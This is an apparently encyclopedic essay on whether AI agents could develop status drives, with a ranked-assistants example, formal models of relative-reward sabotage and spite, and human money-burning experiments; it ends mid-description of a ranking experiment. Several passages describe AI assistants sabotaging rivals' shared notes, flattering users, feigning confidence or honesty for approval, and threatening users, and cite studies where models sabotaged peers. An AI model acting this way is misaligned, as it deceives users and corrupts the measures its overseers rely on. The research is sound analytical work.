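# Status drives in AI agents and the competition they could cause

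## What a status drive is, and how an AI could come to have one

A status drive is a motive to rank higher than others in some group for its own sake, and not only for the benefits that rank brings. People seem to have one. It is a newer question whether an AI agent could have one and what it would do with it. The question comes up mostly because some researchers hope to make future AI systems kind or honest by giving them motives modelled on human social instincts. Those instincts include the wish to outdo others as well as compassion, so a designer who copies compassion may also copy some of that wish. An AI could also develop a status drive without such copying, from training that sets it against rivals or from the human writing it learns from.

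There is little direct evidence about AIs with status drives. Most of the relevant work consists of mathematical models, studies of people and other animals, and small experiments with artificial agents. Each kind needs its own argument for why its results should apply to such AIs.

### Status, rank, dominance and prestige

Status is how much respect, deference or influence a group grants a member. Rank is a member's place in an ordering of the group, such as first or second. The two usually change together, but one can change without the other. If the best player in a chess club moves to another town, the second-best becomes first, though nobody thinks any better of her than before.

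Researchers use "status", "power" and "dominance" inconsistently. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) compares definitions across several fields. Social psychologists and sociologists use "status" for respect or admiration and "power" for control over resources. Personality psychologists use "status", "power" and "dominance" more or less as synonyms. Evolutionary psychologists use "status" as the broad term and treat dominance and prestige as two types of it. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status more narrowly as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, so a bully who is only feared has none. The evolutionary psychologists' broad sense suits AI better because it leaves open whether a status-seeking system would try to win admiration or make itself feared.

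Dominance is standing that others grant out of fear of harm, as they might to a bully or to a boss who could fire them. Prestige is standing that others grant freely out of admiration, usually for skill or knowledge. Henrich and Gil-White's theory of prestige, in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), starts from the fact that humans learn by copying. Someone who wants to copy a skilled hunter has to spend time near him, and defers to him in exchange for that access. One observable difference, according to *Dominance in Humans* by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, is that people approach the prestigious and keep away from the dominant. One person can have both kinds of standing. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a schoolteacher, who controls some students through rewards and punishments while others defer out of respect for the teacher's knowledge.

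A status drive is a desire for more standing, in either form, than others have. Someone who only wants respect can be content when everyone is equally respected, but someone with a status drive can't. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive, and a later paper, *Striving for superiority*, reports evidence that this desire is comparative.

### The ranked assistants

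Suppose a company runs five AI research assistants. Users put each question to all five and sort the answers from best to worst, and the company combines the results into a ranking of the assistants. It trains four of them on the quality of their answers, which human checkers judge by going through the sources and the arithmetic. It trains the fifth on its place in the ranking, because checkers are expensive and the ranking already existed and seemed like a decent measure of quality. Nobody at the company intended to build an AI that seeks status.

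Many AI systems learn by reinforcement. The system tries something, a piece of code called the reward function scores the outcome, and the learning process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function shapes what the system comes to want, where "want" means only that the system steers towards some outcomes and away from others (whether it feels anything is a separate matter). What the system ends up wanting may not exactly match what the function scores. How best to choose such signals is an open problem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* lists them with architectures and learning rules as three ingredients of modern AI, and judges them by far the least explored.

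Suppose the checkers' scores and the users' ranking happen to agree, and the five assistants score 78, 75, 74, 72 and 70, with the fifth assistant in third place with 74. It can move up to second by giving better answers and gaining two points. It can also do so by lowering the score of the assistant on 75 by two points, for instance by leaving errors in a library of notes that they share. Either way it gains one place, so the reward is the same. If instead all five improve by ten points, the users are much better off but the fifth assistant's reward does not change.

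The AI could also rise in the ranking without directly harming its rivals. It could flatter users, or sound more certain than the evidence allows, in the hope that they mistake confidence for quality. The ranking would then diverge from the checkers' scores, and the company could no longer rely on it as a measure of quality. Options like these are plausible. In the experiments in *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), language models reviewing one another's papers could sabotage rivals, and some did.

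The fifth assistant's reward tracks its rank, which is only a proxy for status. Like the chess player, it would gain if a rival disappeared, even if no user thought any better of the assistant.

### Wanting standing, and wanting what it brings

An agent without a status drive may still seek influence. If one of the other four assistants learned that the company gives the top-ranked assistant more computing time, and that more computing time improves answers, it would have a reason to care about the ranking too. For that assistant, a high rank would be an instrumental goal, something it wants only because it helps it get something else.

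In *Social status part 2/2*, an essay on status among people, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI modelled on the human brain, considers two people who want different things, say pizza and sushi. He describes the one who mostly gets their way as "mostly leading". Leading gets you whatever you happen to want, so everyone has some reason to want to lead, whatever their other desires are. Byrnes separates this reason from the possibility that evolution also built in a desire that pushes people toward leading. He compares the two to caution, which can be learned or innate. People avoid playing with loaded guns because they have learned what guns do, while many avoid large harmless spiders because of an innate reaction that knowledge does little to change.

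Likewise, if the company stops handing out extra computing time, the assistant that wanted rank only as a means no longer has a use for rank, but the fifth assistant carries on as before. In principle, one could test for a status drive by removing every benefit of standing and seeing whether the agent still gives something up to gain standing. In practice, this is hard to do cleanly, because standing nearly always brings some benefit, and a capable agent may expect one that the experimenter has not thought of.

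The distinction matters mostly for deciding how to respond to the behaviour. A company can address instrumental status-seeking by changing the incentives, but it would have to change the agent itself to address a status drive. The distinction also limits what rivalry can prove, because an AI that undermines a competitor may have a status drive or may have wanted the competitor's budget.

### Copying human social instincts

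The first way an AI could come to have a status drive is by design, in a system called brain-like AGI. This is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that could do the broad range of mental work people do, and that would learn and be motivated by principles like those of the human brain. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes supposes that somebody has worked out how the human cortex and related brain areas produce intelligence, and asks what that person should do next. He describes such a system as a form of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". It learns a model of the world that it uses to predict what would follow from an action. A critic learns to judge how good a prospect is from the rewards that similar prospects have led to, and an actor favours the plans that the critic rates highly. The programmers can write whatever reward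 function they like into the source code. In humans, evolution has already set the reward function, which includes rewards such as eating when hungry. Present-day language models work differently, since they learn first by predicting text. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so claims about one are conditional on somebody building it.

Byrnes considers the reward function the most important place for designers to intervene, and he looks to people for ideas about what to put there. Two human rewards interest him most. The first, which he calls Sympathy Reward, is the good feeling that comes from thinking that a friend feels good. The second, Approval Reward, is the special case in which the friend's good feeling is about oneself, and it grows into the desire for friends and idols to like us, be impressed by us and give us credit. Approval Reward is the closer of the two to a status drive, and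 Byrnes includes it for safety. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might decide that the kindest thing to do is to strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. In people, Approval Reward also contributes to pride, respect for other people's preferences and a willingness to follow norms.

Suppose programmers make an AI care about the approval of one man, Hugh. Sometimes Hugh approves because the AI was honest or useful, and sometimes because it only seemed to be. The AI is rewarded in every case, so it would naturally learn to come across in ways that Hugh likes. Byrnes thinks that an AI can learn to seem honest more easily than it can learn to be honest, because the other person's reaction immediately shows how it came across. The result would be an AI with "more of a conventional status drive", willing to lie and cheat for approval.

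This argument explains dishonesty more directly than rivalry. Hugh can approve of ten AIs at once, and nothing so far makes any of them care about the others. To have a status drive in the strict sense, an AI would also have to care about being ahead, perhaps because Hugh gives his warmest praise only to the best. Byrnes doubts that even people have an innate drive to lead as such. He suspects they have one drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, and that much of their other status-related behavior follows from these. If he is right, there is no separate status drive for a designer to copy or leave out, although he does list status-seeking among the human traits that an AGI is probably better off without.

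### Training against rivals

The fifth assistant got its motive in the second way, because its developers scored it against others. Programmers have long trained game-playing systems like this by rewarding wins, often in games against copies of the same program, where one side's win is the other's loss. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) explains that, in general, a peer's success lowers an agent's own reward under a relative objective.

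However, a competitive reward doesn't guarantee a competitive motive. If the fifth assistant could raise its rank during training only by giving better answers, it might learn to want to answer well, or it might learn to want to be first and answer well only as a means to that. It would behave the same way in either case until it gained write access to the shared notes, so a developer who looks only at its behaviour in training can't tell which motive it has. Which one training produces probably depends on the opportunities the agent had during training.

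### Learning from human text

A language model could pick up a status drive from the enormous amount of human writing it learns to predict, without a designer copying one into it or competition producing one. That writing is full of office politics, academic feuds and lasting grudges. To predict what someone passed over for promotion would write next, the model has to capture something of how such people behave. If it is then given a rival and a scoreboard, it may behave in a similar way.

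Some evidence suggests that AI agents could have a status drive. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) found that a model cast as a junior trainee gave way to its partner more often than an identical model cast as the senior expert. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, some of which gave up points of their own to reduce a peer's lead. But Barkett measured deference, and a model can defer to someone with a higher title without wanting that title. The second result is stronger evidence of a drive, though an agent playing an envious competitor in one conversation may stop when someone rewords the instructions. A status drive would have to show up across many situations, including ones that do not encourage competition for status.

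Barkett also notes that human hierarchies take time to form, whereas one language model runs in many conversations at once, so a status-seeking habit in the model could spread before anyone noticed. Different sources of a status drive can also combine. A company would most likely build its research assistants from language models, which have already been trained on text about rivalry, and then start to reward one of them for beating the others.

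### What the evidence has to settle

Whether this would cause trouble depends first on how far the competition is zero-sum, meaning that one party's gain equals the others' loss. Places in a ranking are zero-sum, since nobody moves up unless somebody moves down. Leading is also zero-sum in Byrnes's toy model, where two people's shares of the say in a decision have to add up to 100%. Respect is less obviously zero-sum, since the company's users could come to think better of all five assistants at the same time. Status as defined above includes respect, deference and influence, so a status drive might be fiercely competitive or fairly mild, depending on which of them it aims at. Even a strict contest for places can leave bystanders better off if the contestants compete by writing better answers.

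An assistant that seeks status through admiration has some reason to be useful to the people it wants to impress. One that seeks status through fear might threaten to delete a user's work. These strategies look very different among humans, but it isn't clear that they would stay so different in a system that could fake competence or manipulate its admirers.

An agent with a status drive compares itself with some set of agents, its comparison group. For the fifth assistant, the ranking determines the group, which is four other AIs. The company could change that group by adding a second copy of the fifth assistant to the ranking, or by ranking a human researcher's answers alongside the AIs'. A reward modelled on human instincts would not include a list of rivals, so the AI would have to work out for itself whom it was competing with.

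## Formal models of agents that care about relative standing

Once an agent has a comparison group, a simple formula can express how much it cares about its standing there. In a group of n agents, agent i's reward r is its own payoff x minus β times the average payoff of the others:

rᵢ = xᵢ − β × (average payoff of the other n − 1 agents)

The payoff can be anything that agents hold in different amounts, such as money, test scores or the respect of an audience. The comparison weight β sets how strongly the others' gains lower the agent's own reward. At β = 0, the agent ignores the others' payoffs. At β = 0.5, if every other agent gains two points, the agent's reward falls as much as if it had lost one point itself. At β = 1, its reward depends only on the gap between its own payoff and theirs.

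### Adding up the rewards

The sum of all agents' rewards measures how far the competition is zero-sum. Each agent's payoff counts in full toward its own reward, while the other n − 1 agents each subtract β/(n − 1) of it from theirs, which comes to β times the payoff. The rewards therefore sum to (1 − β) times the total payoff.

When β = 1, the agents' rewards always sum to zero, so one agent can gain only if others lose. When β is below 1, all the agents' rewards can rise together if the total payoff can grow. When β is above 1, the agents' combined reward rises when the total payoff falls.

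Two players with β = 1 each care only about their lead over the other, a case familiar in game theory. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that replacing each player's payoff with its lead over the other turns any two-person game into a zero-sum one, even if the players had no conflict to begin with. For example, if two rowers share a boat and split the prize equally, neither can get ahead of the other by winning, so they have no reason to row if both have β = 1.

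An agent with β = 1 also differs from one that merely believes the world is zero-sum. The believer may care only about its own payoff but always choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin that makes sense in zero-sum games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven asked whether maximin harms its user in games where everyone could gain. It doesn't always, because in some games two maximin players both do better than two players in a Nash equilibrium, where each one's choice is the best reply to the other's. Where maximin does harm its user, better information might correct the belief behind it. Information would not change the agent with β = 1, which may already know that everyone could gain but is indifferent to gains that everyone shares.

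Ranks behave like the β = 1 case at any group size. The places in a group of n always sum to 1 + 2 + ... + n, or n(n + 1)/2. For the five ranked assistants the sum is 15, however good their answers are. Ties don't change it if tied agents each get the average of the places they share. If an agent's reward combines its own payoff with a bonus for rank, only the bonus is a fixed-sum contest, and the agents still share an interest in raising their payoffs.

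### When sabotage pays

Suppose two assistants earn 10 points each, and either can give up 2 points to make the other lose 5, for instance by spending time planting errors in the other's notes. Each assistant's reward is its own points minus β times the other's points. Sabotage lowers the saboteur's reward by 2 and raises it by 5β, so it increases that reward overall when β exceeds 2/5. At β = 0.5, each assistant's reward is 5 if neither sabotages and 1.5 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur's reward is 5.5 and the other's is 1.

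| | Payoffs | Rewards at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 |
| One sabotages | 8 and 5 | 5.5 and 1 |
| Both sabotage | 3 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

Sabotage gains an assistant half a point whatever the other does. It gets 5.5 instead of 5 if the other doesn't sabotage, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other does. So both sabotage and end up with 1.5, when each could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises only because the assistants compare themselves with each other. Without the comparison (β = 0), an assistant would lose 2 points by sabotaging.

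In general, an agent gains by harming a single opponent when β exceeds the agent's own loss divided by the opponent's loss. So a weak status drive can cause trouble if the agent loses little by doing harm. An AI agent with write access to a rival's files might do 100 points of damage for 1 point of effort, in which case any β above 0.01 would be enough.

If β is between 0.4 and 1, both assistants would prefer a truce to mutual sabotage, and they might be able to keep one if they met repeatedly and could punish each other for breaking it. At β = 1, each assistant gets a reward of 0 either way, so neither gains from a truce. The company still does, because it gets 20 points of work instead of 6. Above 1, both assistants would prefer mutual sabotage.

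A status drive can also stop an agent from helping. Say that an assistant can pay 2 points to tidy a shared library of notes, which makes both assistants 5 points better off. Its own payoff rises by 3 and the other's by 5, so its reward changes by 3 − 5β, and it stops tidying once β passes 0.6. (At β = 0.5 the same assistant would both tidy the library and sabotage its rival, if it had the chance to do each.)

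This is because any benefit the two share is multiplied by 1 − β in their rewards. In *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) give a general example of this situation in which two players contribute to a public good. When each player cares only about the difference in payoffs, the benefit of the public good cancels out and only the costs remain, so neither player contributes anything, however valuable the good is. They also mention experiments, the earliest from the 1970s, that suggest real players consider relative payoffs.

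### Larger groups

With eleven agents, harming one rival is much less attractive. A loss of 5 for one of ten rivals lowers their average by 0.5. The saboteur gives up 2 points and gains 0.5β, so sabotage is worthwhile only if β exceeds 4. The threshold is the number of points the saboteur gives up times n − 1, divided by the harm, which gives 0.8 for three agents and 1.2 for four. With these payoffs, an agent with β of 1 or less would never sabotage a single rival in a group of four or more.

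When sabotage brings down one rival, the others gain along with the saboteur, because the average they compare themselves with falls too. The saboteur bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with nine bystanders, each of whom would rather somebody else did the work.

A larger group doesn't protect against harm that hits all the other agents at once, though. If eleven assistants rely on the same library of notes, one of them could keep a correct copy and leave errors in the shared one. If it loses 2 points by doing this and each of the ten others loses 5, the others' average falls by 5 and the threshold is again 2/5.

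A prize for rank also makes it worthwhile to harm a single rival, even in a large group. Suppose an agent has 10 points, the agent just above it has 12, the agent just below has 6, and each place is worth 3 points. If the agent gives up 2 points to reduce the score of the one above by 5, it has 8 points and its rival has 7. It loses 2 points and gains a place worth 3, regardless of how many agents are ranked. Scores are closer together in crowded rankings, so an agent can overtake more rivals this way, but it may also fall behind an agent close below it.

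The two rewards lead an agent to sabotage different rivals. An agent that compares itself with the average doesn't care whose payoff falls, so it would pick whichever rival is easiest to harm, while an agent that cares about rank would pick the one just ahead of it.

### Positional goods and arms races

A positional good is one whose value depends on having more or better of it than others have. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for a somewhat wider class of goods. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his concept as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased much, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include paintings by Old Masters, beautiful landscapes, suburban land, status symbols and leadership jobs.

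These goods are scarce for different reasons. Nobody can make more Old Masters. A quiet suburb becomes less quiet as people move there for the quiet. A status symbol loses its value as more people get one, because people enjoy it for being rare. Only the last kind involves a desire for relative standing. Someone who wants a view of the harbour might be content if all her neighbours had an equally good one, but someone who wants a better view than theirs would not.

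Economic growth can produce more of most things, but Hirsch argues in the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that it can't satisfy the desire for distinction or leadership positions. The comparison formula gives a similar result when β = 1. If every payoff in a group doubles from 10 to 20, an agent with β = 1 still gets a reward of zero, while the reward of an agent with β = 0.5 doubles from 5 to 10.

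Hirsch called competition for positional goods a zero-sum game. Tyssedal considers this only roughly right, because a nearly fixed supply can still grow a little. The competition can also be worse than zero-sum, because competing uses up time and money. If three attractive jobs have many applicants, the three best-qualified get them. When the others respond by studying for longer, everyone has to study for longer, but there are still only three jobs. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch's book, compares this to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone does the same.

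Robert Frank, whose version of the concept most economists now use, describes such escalation as an arms race. When one person spends more on a house or a car, everyone else's relative position falls, so they spend more to catch up. They all end up working and spending more than they would like, while their ranking stays roughly the same. Economists have used the idea to explain overwork and low saving, and to argue for taxes on consumption.

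A standard contest model shows how much a status drive can add to this waste. Two contestants bid for a prize worth 100. Each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total bids, and both pay their bids whether or not they win. If they care only about their own payoffs, each bids 25 in equilibrium. With a comparison weight of β, each bids 25 × (1 + β), which is 37.5 at β = 0.5 and 50 at β = 1. Each one's chance of winning is still one half, but at β = 1 their combined bids equal the full value of the prize.

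Whether this is wasteful depends on what the bids consist of. As with the ranked assistants, bystanders gain if the contestants compete by writing better answers, and they gain more if the status drive is stronger. Nye, in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, sees competition for positional goods as "a positive force for the democratization of the benefits of economic growth".

Many contests for relative standing also produce benefits that others share. Donald Hirsch makes this point about education in *Note Biografiche*, a collection of notes about his father Fred. A degree helps its holder get ahead of other applicants, but a better-educated workforce may also make everyone more prosperous.

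### Selection for spite in small populations

So far β has been a given feature of the agent. Researchers can use evolutionary models to study whether selection would produce agents that behave as if they had a high β, even if nobody intended it.

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone in a population uses it, a different strategy used by a few individuals can't spread. John Maynard Smith's definition assumed an infinite population. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended it to finite populations and found that a stable player is "spiteful", meaning it acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own. The smaller the population, the more spiteful the player is.

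Selection in a finite population acts as though β were 1, even if the agents have no wish to be ahead of anyone. In the sabotage example, suppose there are three agents, and those with higher payoffs than the others leave more copies of their behaviour in the next generation. The saboteur ends up with 8 points and its rivals with 10 and 5. The rivals average 7.5, so the saboteur is ahead and sabotage spreads, although the saboteur lost 2 points by it. With four agents, the rivals have 10, 10 and 5, an average of about 8.3, and the saboteur falls behind. In an infinite population, harming one rival does not change the average.

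Duersch and colleagues show that, for two players, a strategy is stable in Schaffer's sense exactly when it is a solution of the zero-sum game the players would face if each cared only about its lead. In one of their examples, the result is very inefficient. Both players get 4 if they both choose A, and nothing if they both choose B. If one chooses A and the other B, the A player gets 1 and the B player gets 2. A always gives a player the higher payoff, but B is the stable strategy because a B player never falls behind. An agent that followed the comparison formula with β above 2/3 would choose B, whatever the other did.

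Duersch and colleagues prove that a contest has no stable strategy when every strategy loses to some other one, as in rock-paper-scissors. In such a contest, agents that compete only for the lead could keep changing tactics forever.

Biologists and economists have disputed how far spite can spread. Knowlton and Parker (1979), in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, discuss an earlier suggestion that animals might defend larger territories than they need because this shuts others out. According to Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, Knowlton and Parker found that such spite could persist only to a small extent and in small populations. Morgan and Steiglitz argue that it can also spread in large populations, but only if survival depends partly on who comes out ahead in one-on-one contests, as well as on how an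 individual does compared with the population average.

Morgan and Steiglitz use the comparison formula for two agents, replacing each individual's payoff with its own payoff minus a weight, between 0 and 1, times its opponent's. They simulated a population of 1,000 individuals that met in pairs over a resource worth 0.4. "Doves" shared it, "hawks" took all of it from doves, and two hawks fought at a cost of 0.6, which left each of them 0.1 worse off on average. The number of hawks settled at 667 with a weight of 0 and at 815 with a weight of 0.1. With weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the doves died out, and each individual then lost an average of 0.1 per meeting, whereas in a population of doves each would have gained 0.2. Morgan and Steiglitz think the weight is probably small in real animals, since the population's average payoff also matters for survival.

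Selection doesn't always favour spite. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, let populations with different values of β compete in three versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Selection favoured β = 0 in one version and β = 1 in another, and no single value won in the third. These results are hard to interpret because each population grows at the rate of its comparison-adjusted payoff. A spiteful population therefore grows faster merely because its members' opponents have negative payoffs, as happens in the game where β = 1 wins.

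Spite could also make conflicts more violent. Konrad and Morath's *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2013) applies Schaffer's definition to small groups, such as neighbouring countries, that can either share resources peacefully or fight. Players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions that players in an ordinary Nash equilibrium would accept.

These models would apply to AI systems if developers built each new generation from the best-scoring of a few competing systems, because training would then select for relative success. The saboteur would gain no advantage if developers instead kept every system that scored above a fixed bar. If the bar were 9 points, the saboteur would fail with 8 and the rival it had left alone would pass.

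### Shares of a decision

In the models above, agents compare payoffs. The model of "leading" in Byrnes's *Social status part 1/2* (2024) concerns something closer to influence. Two people's actions depend on the average of their preferences, weighted by each person's share of the say, and these shares must add up to 100%.

Byrnes gives the example of Alice and Beth, who have to order food for a meeting. Alice values pizza at 3 and sushi at 4, and Beth values pizza at 5 and sushi at 2. With equal shares, pizza averages 4 and sushi averages 3, so they order pizza. They order sushi only if Alice's share is above 75%, because Beth cares more about the choice.

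If Alice and Beth each want to be 60% leader, their claims add up to 120% and at least one of them has to give way. Byrnes points out that they also conflict if Alice wants 90% and Beth wants 20%, even though Beth isn't trying to overtake Alice. In his example, a mother gently asks her adult daughter to break up with her girlfriend. The mother is claiming perhaps 10% of the decision, but the daughter feels entitled to 100%. A model based only on rank would not capture this conflict, because both agree that the daughter should mostly decide.

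Byrnes compares the situation to a tug-of-war. When both sides want to pull slightly harder than the other, both soon pull with all their strength, but when both would rather lead less, they become more and more deferential. He thinks the second pattern is more common among people, because someone who leads too much may hurt others' feelings or get a reputation as a jerk.

One reader objected that Byrnes presupposed conflict and committed the "zero-sum fallacy". Byrnes answered that friends obviously look for compromises, but that two people's preferences are never exactly the same, and the remaining differences have to be resolved somehow. In his model, two people's shares of the decisions always add up to 100%, but both people can be content with their shares, as when a tourist in a dangerous country wants her guide to make 90% of the decisions and the guide wants that too.

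Byrnes also notes that a shared goal can remove the conflict. If Alice and Beth both want only for the client presentation to go well, neither cares whose wishes count for more. They may disagree about how to achieve that, but each would gladly follow whoever was right. The conflict would remain if Alice wanted to lead for its own sake, because Beth would still have to give up some of her share.

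The model's numbers for pizza and sushi have no natural unit, which is a bigger problem for AI than for people. Changing Alice's to 3,000 and 4,000 would leave her preferences the same, but she would get sushi even with equal shares. Byrnes's main answer is that people are similar enough for us to say meaningfully that Beth wants pizza more than Alice wants sushi. This answer is much weaker when comparing a human with an AI, whose reward numbers may be on any scale its programmers chose. His second answer is that changes in someone's share are meaningful even if its absolute size is not, so one could still tell that an AI was pushing for more say than it had before.

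### Joining many hierarchies

A common reply to arguments like these is that status need not be zero-sum, because people can join many hierarchies. A chess club and a choir each have a best member, and someone who is bad at chess may sing well, so with enough clubs everyone could be good at something.

Suppose Ada cares mostly about chess and Ben mostly about singing. Being the best at their favourite activity is worth 3 points to each of them, and being the best at the other one is worth 1. If Ada is the better chess player and Ben the better singer, they get 3 points each. If it is the other way round, they get 1 each. The total can be 6 or 2, so the reply is right that the situation as a whole is not zero-sum.

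It also reduces the incentive to fight. Ada would gain only 1 point by taking first place in the choir from Ben, who would lose 3, so he would defend his place much harder than she would attack it. Byrnes's account is consistent with this, because he treats status as a shared understanding of how much someone can lead in a particular context. In *Social status part 2/2*, for example, a tourist who follows her guide through the subway may push back at once if the guide starts making racist jokes.

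But the chess club still has only one first place, and a rival who also loves chess can have it only if Ada doesn't. The gain in the example comes entirely from Ada and Ben wanting different things. If each valued chess as much as singing, the total would be the same whoever won, and adding a second club would only give them another contest.

New hierarchies also have to be good substitutes for the old ones. Tyssedal observes that a fixed supply matters little in practice when people can easily turn to something else. Anyone can found a chess club and be its champion, but this will not satisfy someone who wants to be the national champion. First place in a hierarchy brings respect only if other people care about that hierarchy, and their attention is limited too. People also compare hierarchies with one another, so someone who wants to stand high in society as a whole, and who knows that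 most people admire surgeons more than choir singers, is again competing in a single ranking.

The reply is weaker still for some AI agents. A person who keeps losing at chess can take up singing and learn to care about it. The fifth assistant can't do the same, because it is rewarded only for its place in the company's ranking.

An AI that could choose its own hierarchies would have more freedom, but it might leave little room for anyone else to come first. People can share out first places partly because nobody has time to compete for all of them. A chess champion, for example, may not have time to compete as a singer. An AI that could run many copies at once might enter every contest it cared about. If it were also better than its rivals at most of them, new hierarchies would only give it more contests to win.

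## Experiments on whether people pay to outrank others

Economists study how much people care about relative position by offering them choices between having more and having more than others. Some of these choices are hypothetical, while in others people spend real money to lower someone else's position or to move up a ranking that has no cash prize.

### Choosing between incomes

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked 257 students, staff and faculty at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two societies with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others. Under the comparison formula, anyone with a β above about 0.29 would choose the first society.

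The answers varied by good. Physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional, and vacation time was the least, according to passages from the survey quoted in *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A long holiday is just as long if the neighbours have one too. But attractiveness and intelligence help people compete for jobs and partners, so respondents might want to be ahead in them only for those benefits. They might want a higher relative income for similar reasons, even at fixed prices, because someone who earns half as much as everyone else will probably miss out on the best houses. The survey can't distinguish a status drive from these instrumental reasons.

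Later surveys differ on who cares most about relative standing. In 2005, Solnick and Hemenway found no significant influence of age, gender or income, while another survey that the post quotes found that women cared more than men about relative income and consumption.

The 1998 survey doesn't support the claim that income matters mainly as a way of feeling superior, since about half the respondents chose the higher income even though everyone else would earn twice as much as they did. Some people use such results to make that claim, which would explain why richer people are happier than poorer ones at any given time although economic growth doesn't seem to raise overall happiness. The economist Bryan Caplan rejects it in *People Barely Care About Relative Income* (2025).

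The respondents were also choosing between imaginary incomes, but a different kind of experiment, in which people can destroy each other's money, offers some reassurance on this point. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) describes a comparison by Masclet and Rebière of real and hypothetical stakes. People destroyed slightly less when the money was real, but they responded in the same way to the price of destruction and to who was richer.

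### Burning other people's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) let 116 people at Warwick University, mostly students, destroy real money belonging to others. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by screens, and first bet on random draws for ten rounds. The experimenters openly favoured two players in each group, chosen because their surnames came early in the alphabet. They gave these two 130 units of an experimental currency per round instead of 100, and then a gift of 500 more. The favoured players then had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Each player next had one anonymous chance to "burn" the others' money. Burners gained no money and paid between 2% and 25% of the amount they destroyed, depending on the session.

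In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, 62.5% of the players burned, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings this way. They had expected a price of 25% to end burning, but the share of players who burned was much the same at that price as at lower ones. The average amount burned was lower, at about 525 units against 940. Players who expected to lose everything could burn for free, since nobody's balance could fall below zero, but this probably explains little of the burning, because burners and non-burners went bankrupt at nearly the same rate.

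The comparison formula does not easily explain these results. In a group of four, an agent that compares itself with the average gains by burning one rival's money if β exceeds three times the price. That threshold is 0.06 at the lowest price and 0.75 at the highest, so an increase from one to the other should stop anyone whose β lies in between from burning money. Either almost no one had a β in that range, or the burners had other motives.

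In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, most players burned at least as much money from the richest of the others as from the second-richest, and at least as much from the second-richest as from the third. Zizzo and Oswald call this rank egalitarianism. The formal models, in which people compare themselves with the average or by rank, don't explain this pattern, but burning the most money from the richest does make the group more equal. Poorer players also targeted money that others had received as gifts more than money they had won by betting, which looks like anger at unfairness. A companion paper, *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000), reports three experiments in which 80% of the people who burned or redistributed money followed the egalitarian pattern.

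The favoured players burned others' money too, but they targeted winnings more than gifts. Zizzo and Oswald think many of them expected the others to burn their money and wanted to retaliate in advance; one wrote in the questionnaire of having "fried them first".

Later experimenters tried to remove unfairness from the game. In the joy-of-destruction game, which Abbink and Sadrieh introduced in 2009, two anonymous players receive sums that are equal on average, and each can destroy some of the other's money for no material gain. Some versions also remove the fear of losing money to the other player by letting only one player destroy. Jeon and Mago report that 11% and 15.5% of players still destroyed money in two such experiments, while almost nobody did in two others.

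Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants, covering several games in which people could reduce others' earnings without expecting to profit. People did so in about 30% of the cases where they could, and destroyed about 20% of the maximum amount. The rate was 60% in "vendetta" games, where two players take turns stealing from each other, but 14% in games about cooperation and punishment.

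It is unclear whether any of this behavior comes from a status drive. Sanjaya (2023), in *Antisocial behavior in experiments*, reviewed 46 studies and found that the main motives were reducing inequality and pure spite. Wanting to reduce inequality is nearly the opposite of a status drive, since equal shares would satisfy it. Spite is harder to classify. In joy-of-destruction games, a player who starts with the same sum as another and destroys the other's money knows that she is now ahead. Jeon and Mago argue that anonymity prevents status-seeking in these games, but it only stops other people from seeing who is ahead.

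Other evidence better fits a wish to be ahead. In *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*, Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen varied how much money the decider and the victim started with. Deciders destroyed more of the victim's money when they were ahead than when they were behind, and destruction was especially common when the two started with equal amounts. But the pattern reversed when the researchers presented equivalent choices as creating money instead of destroying it. Someone who only wanted a bigger lead would choose the same way under either description.

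### Sabotage for a place in a ranking

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) showed people an explicit ranking in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, which the money-burning experiments never did. They made sure that a high rank earned nobody any money, so their study came close to a clean test for a status drive.

Charness and colleagues studied 585 undergraduates in Rennes and Lyon. In each of ten rounds, the computer put the students into new groups of three and gave them two minutes to decode numbers into letters, a task the researchers chose because it was boring. Everyone earned one euro per round, whatever they did, and could read a magazine instead of working.

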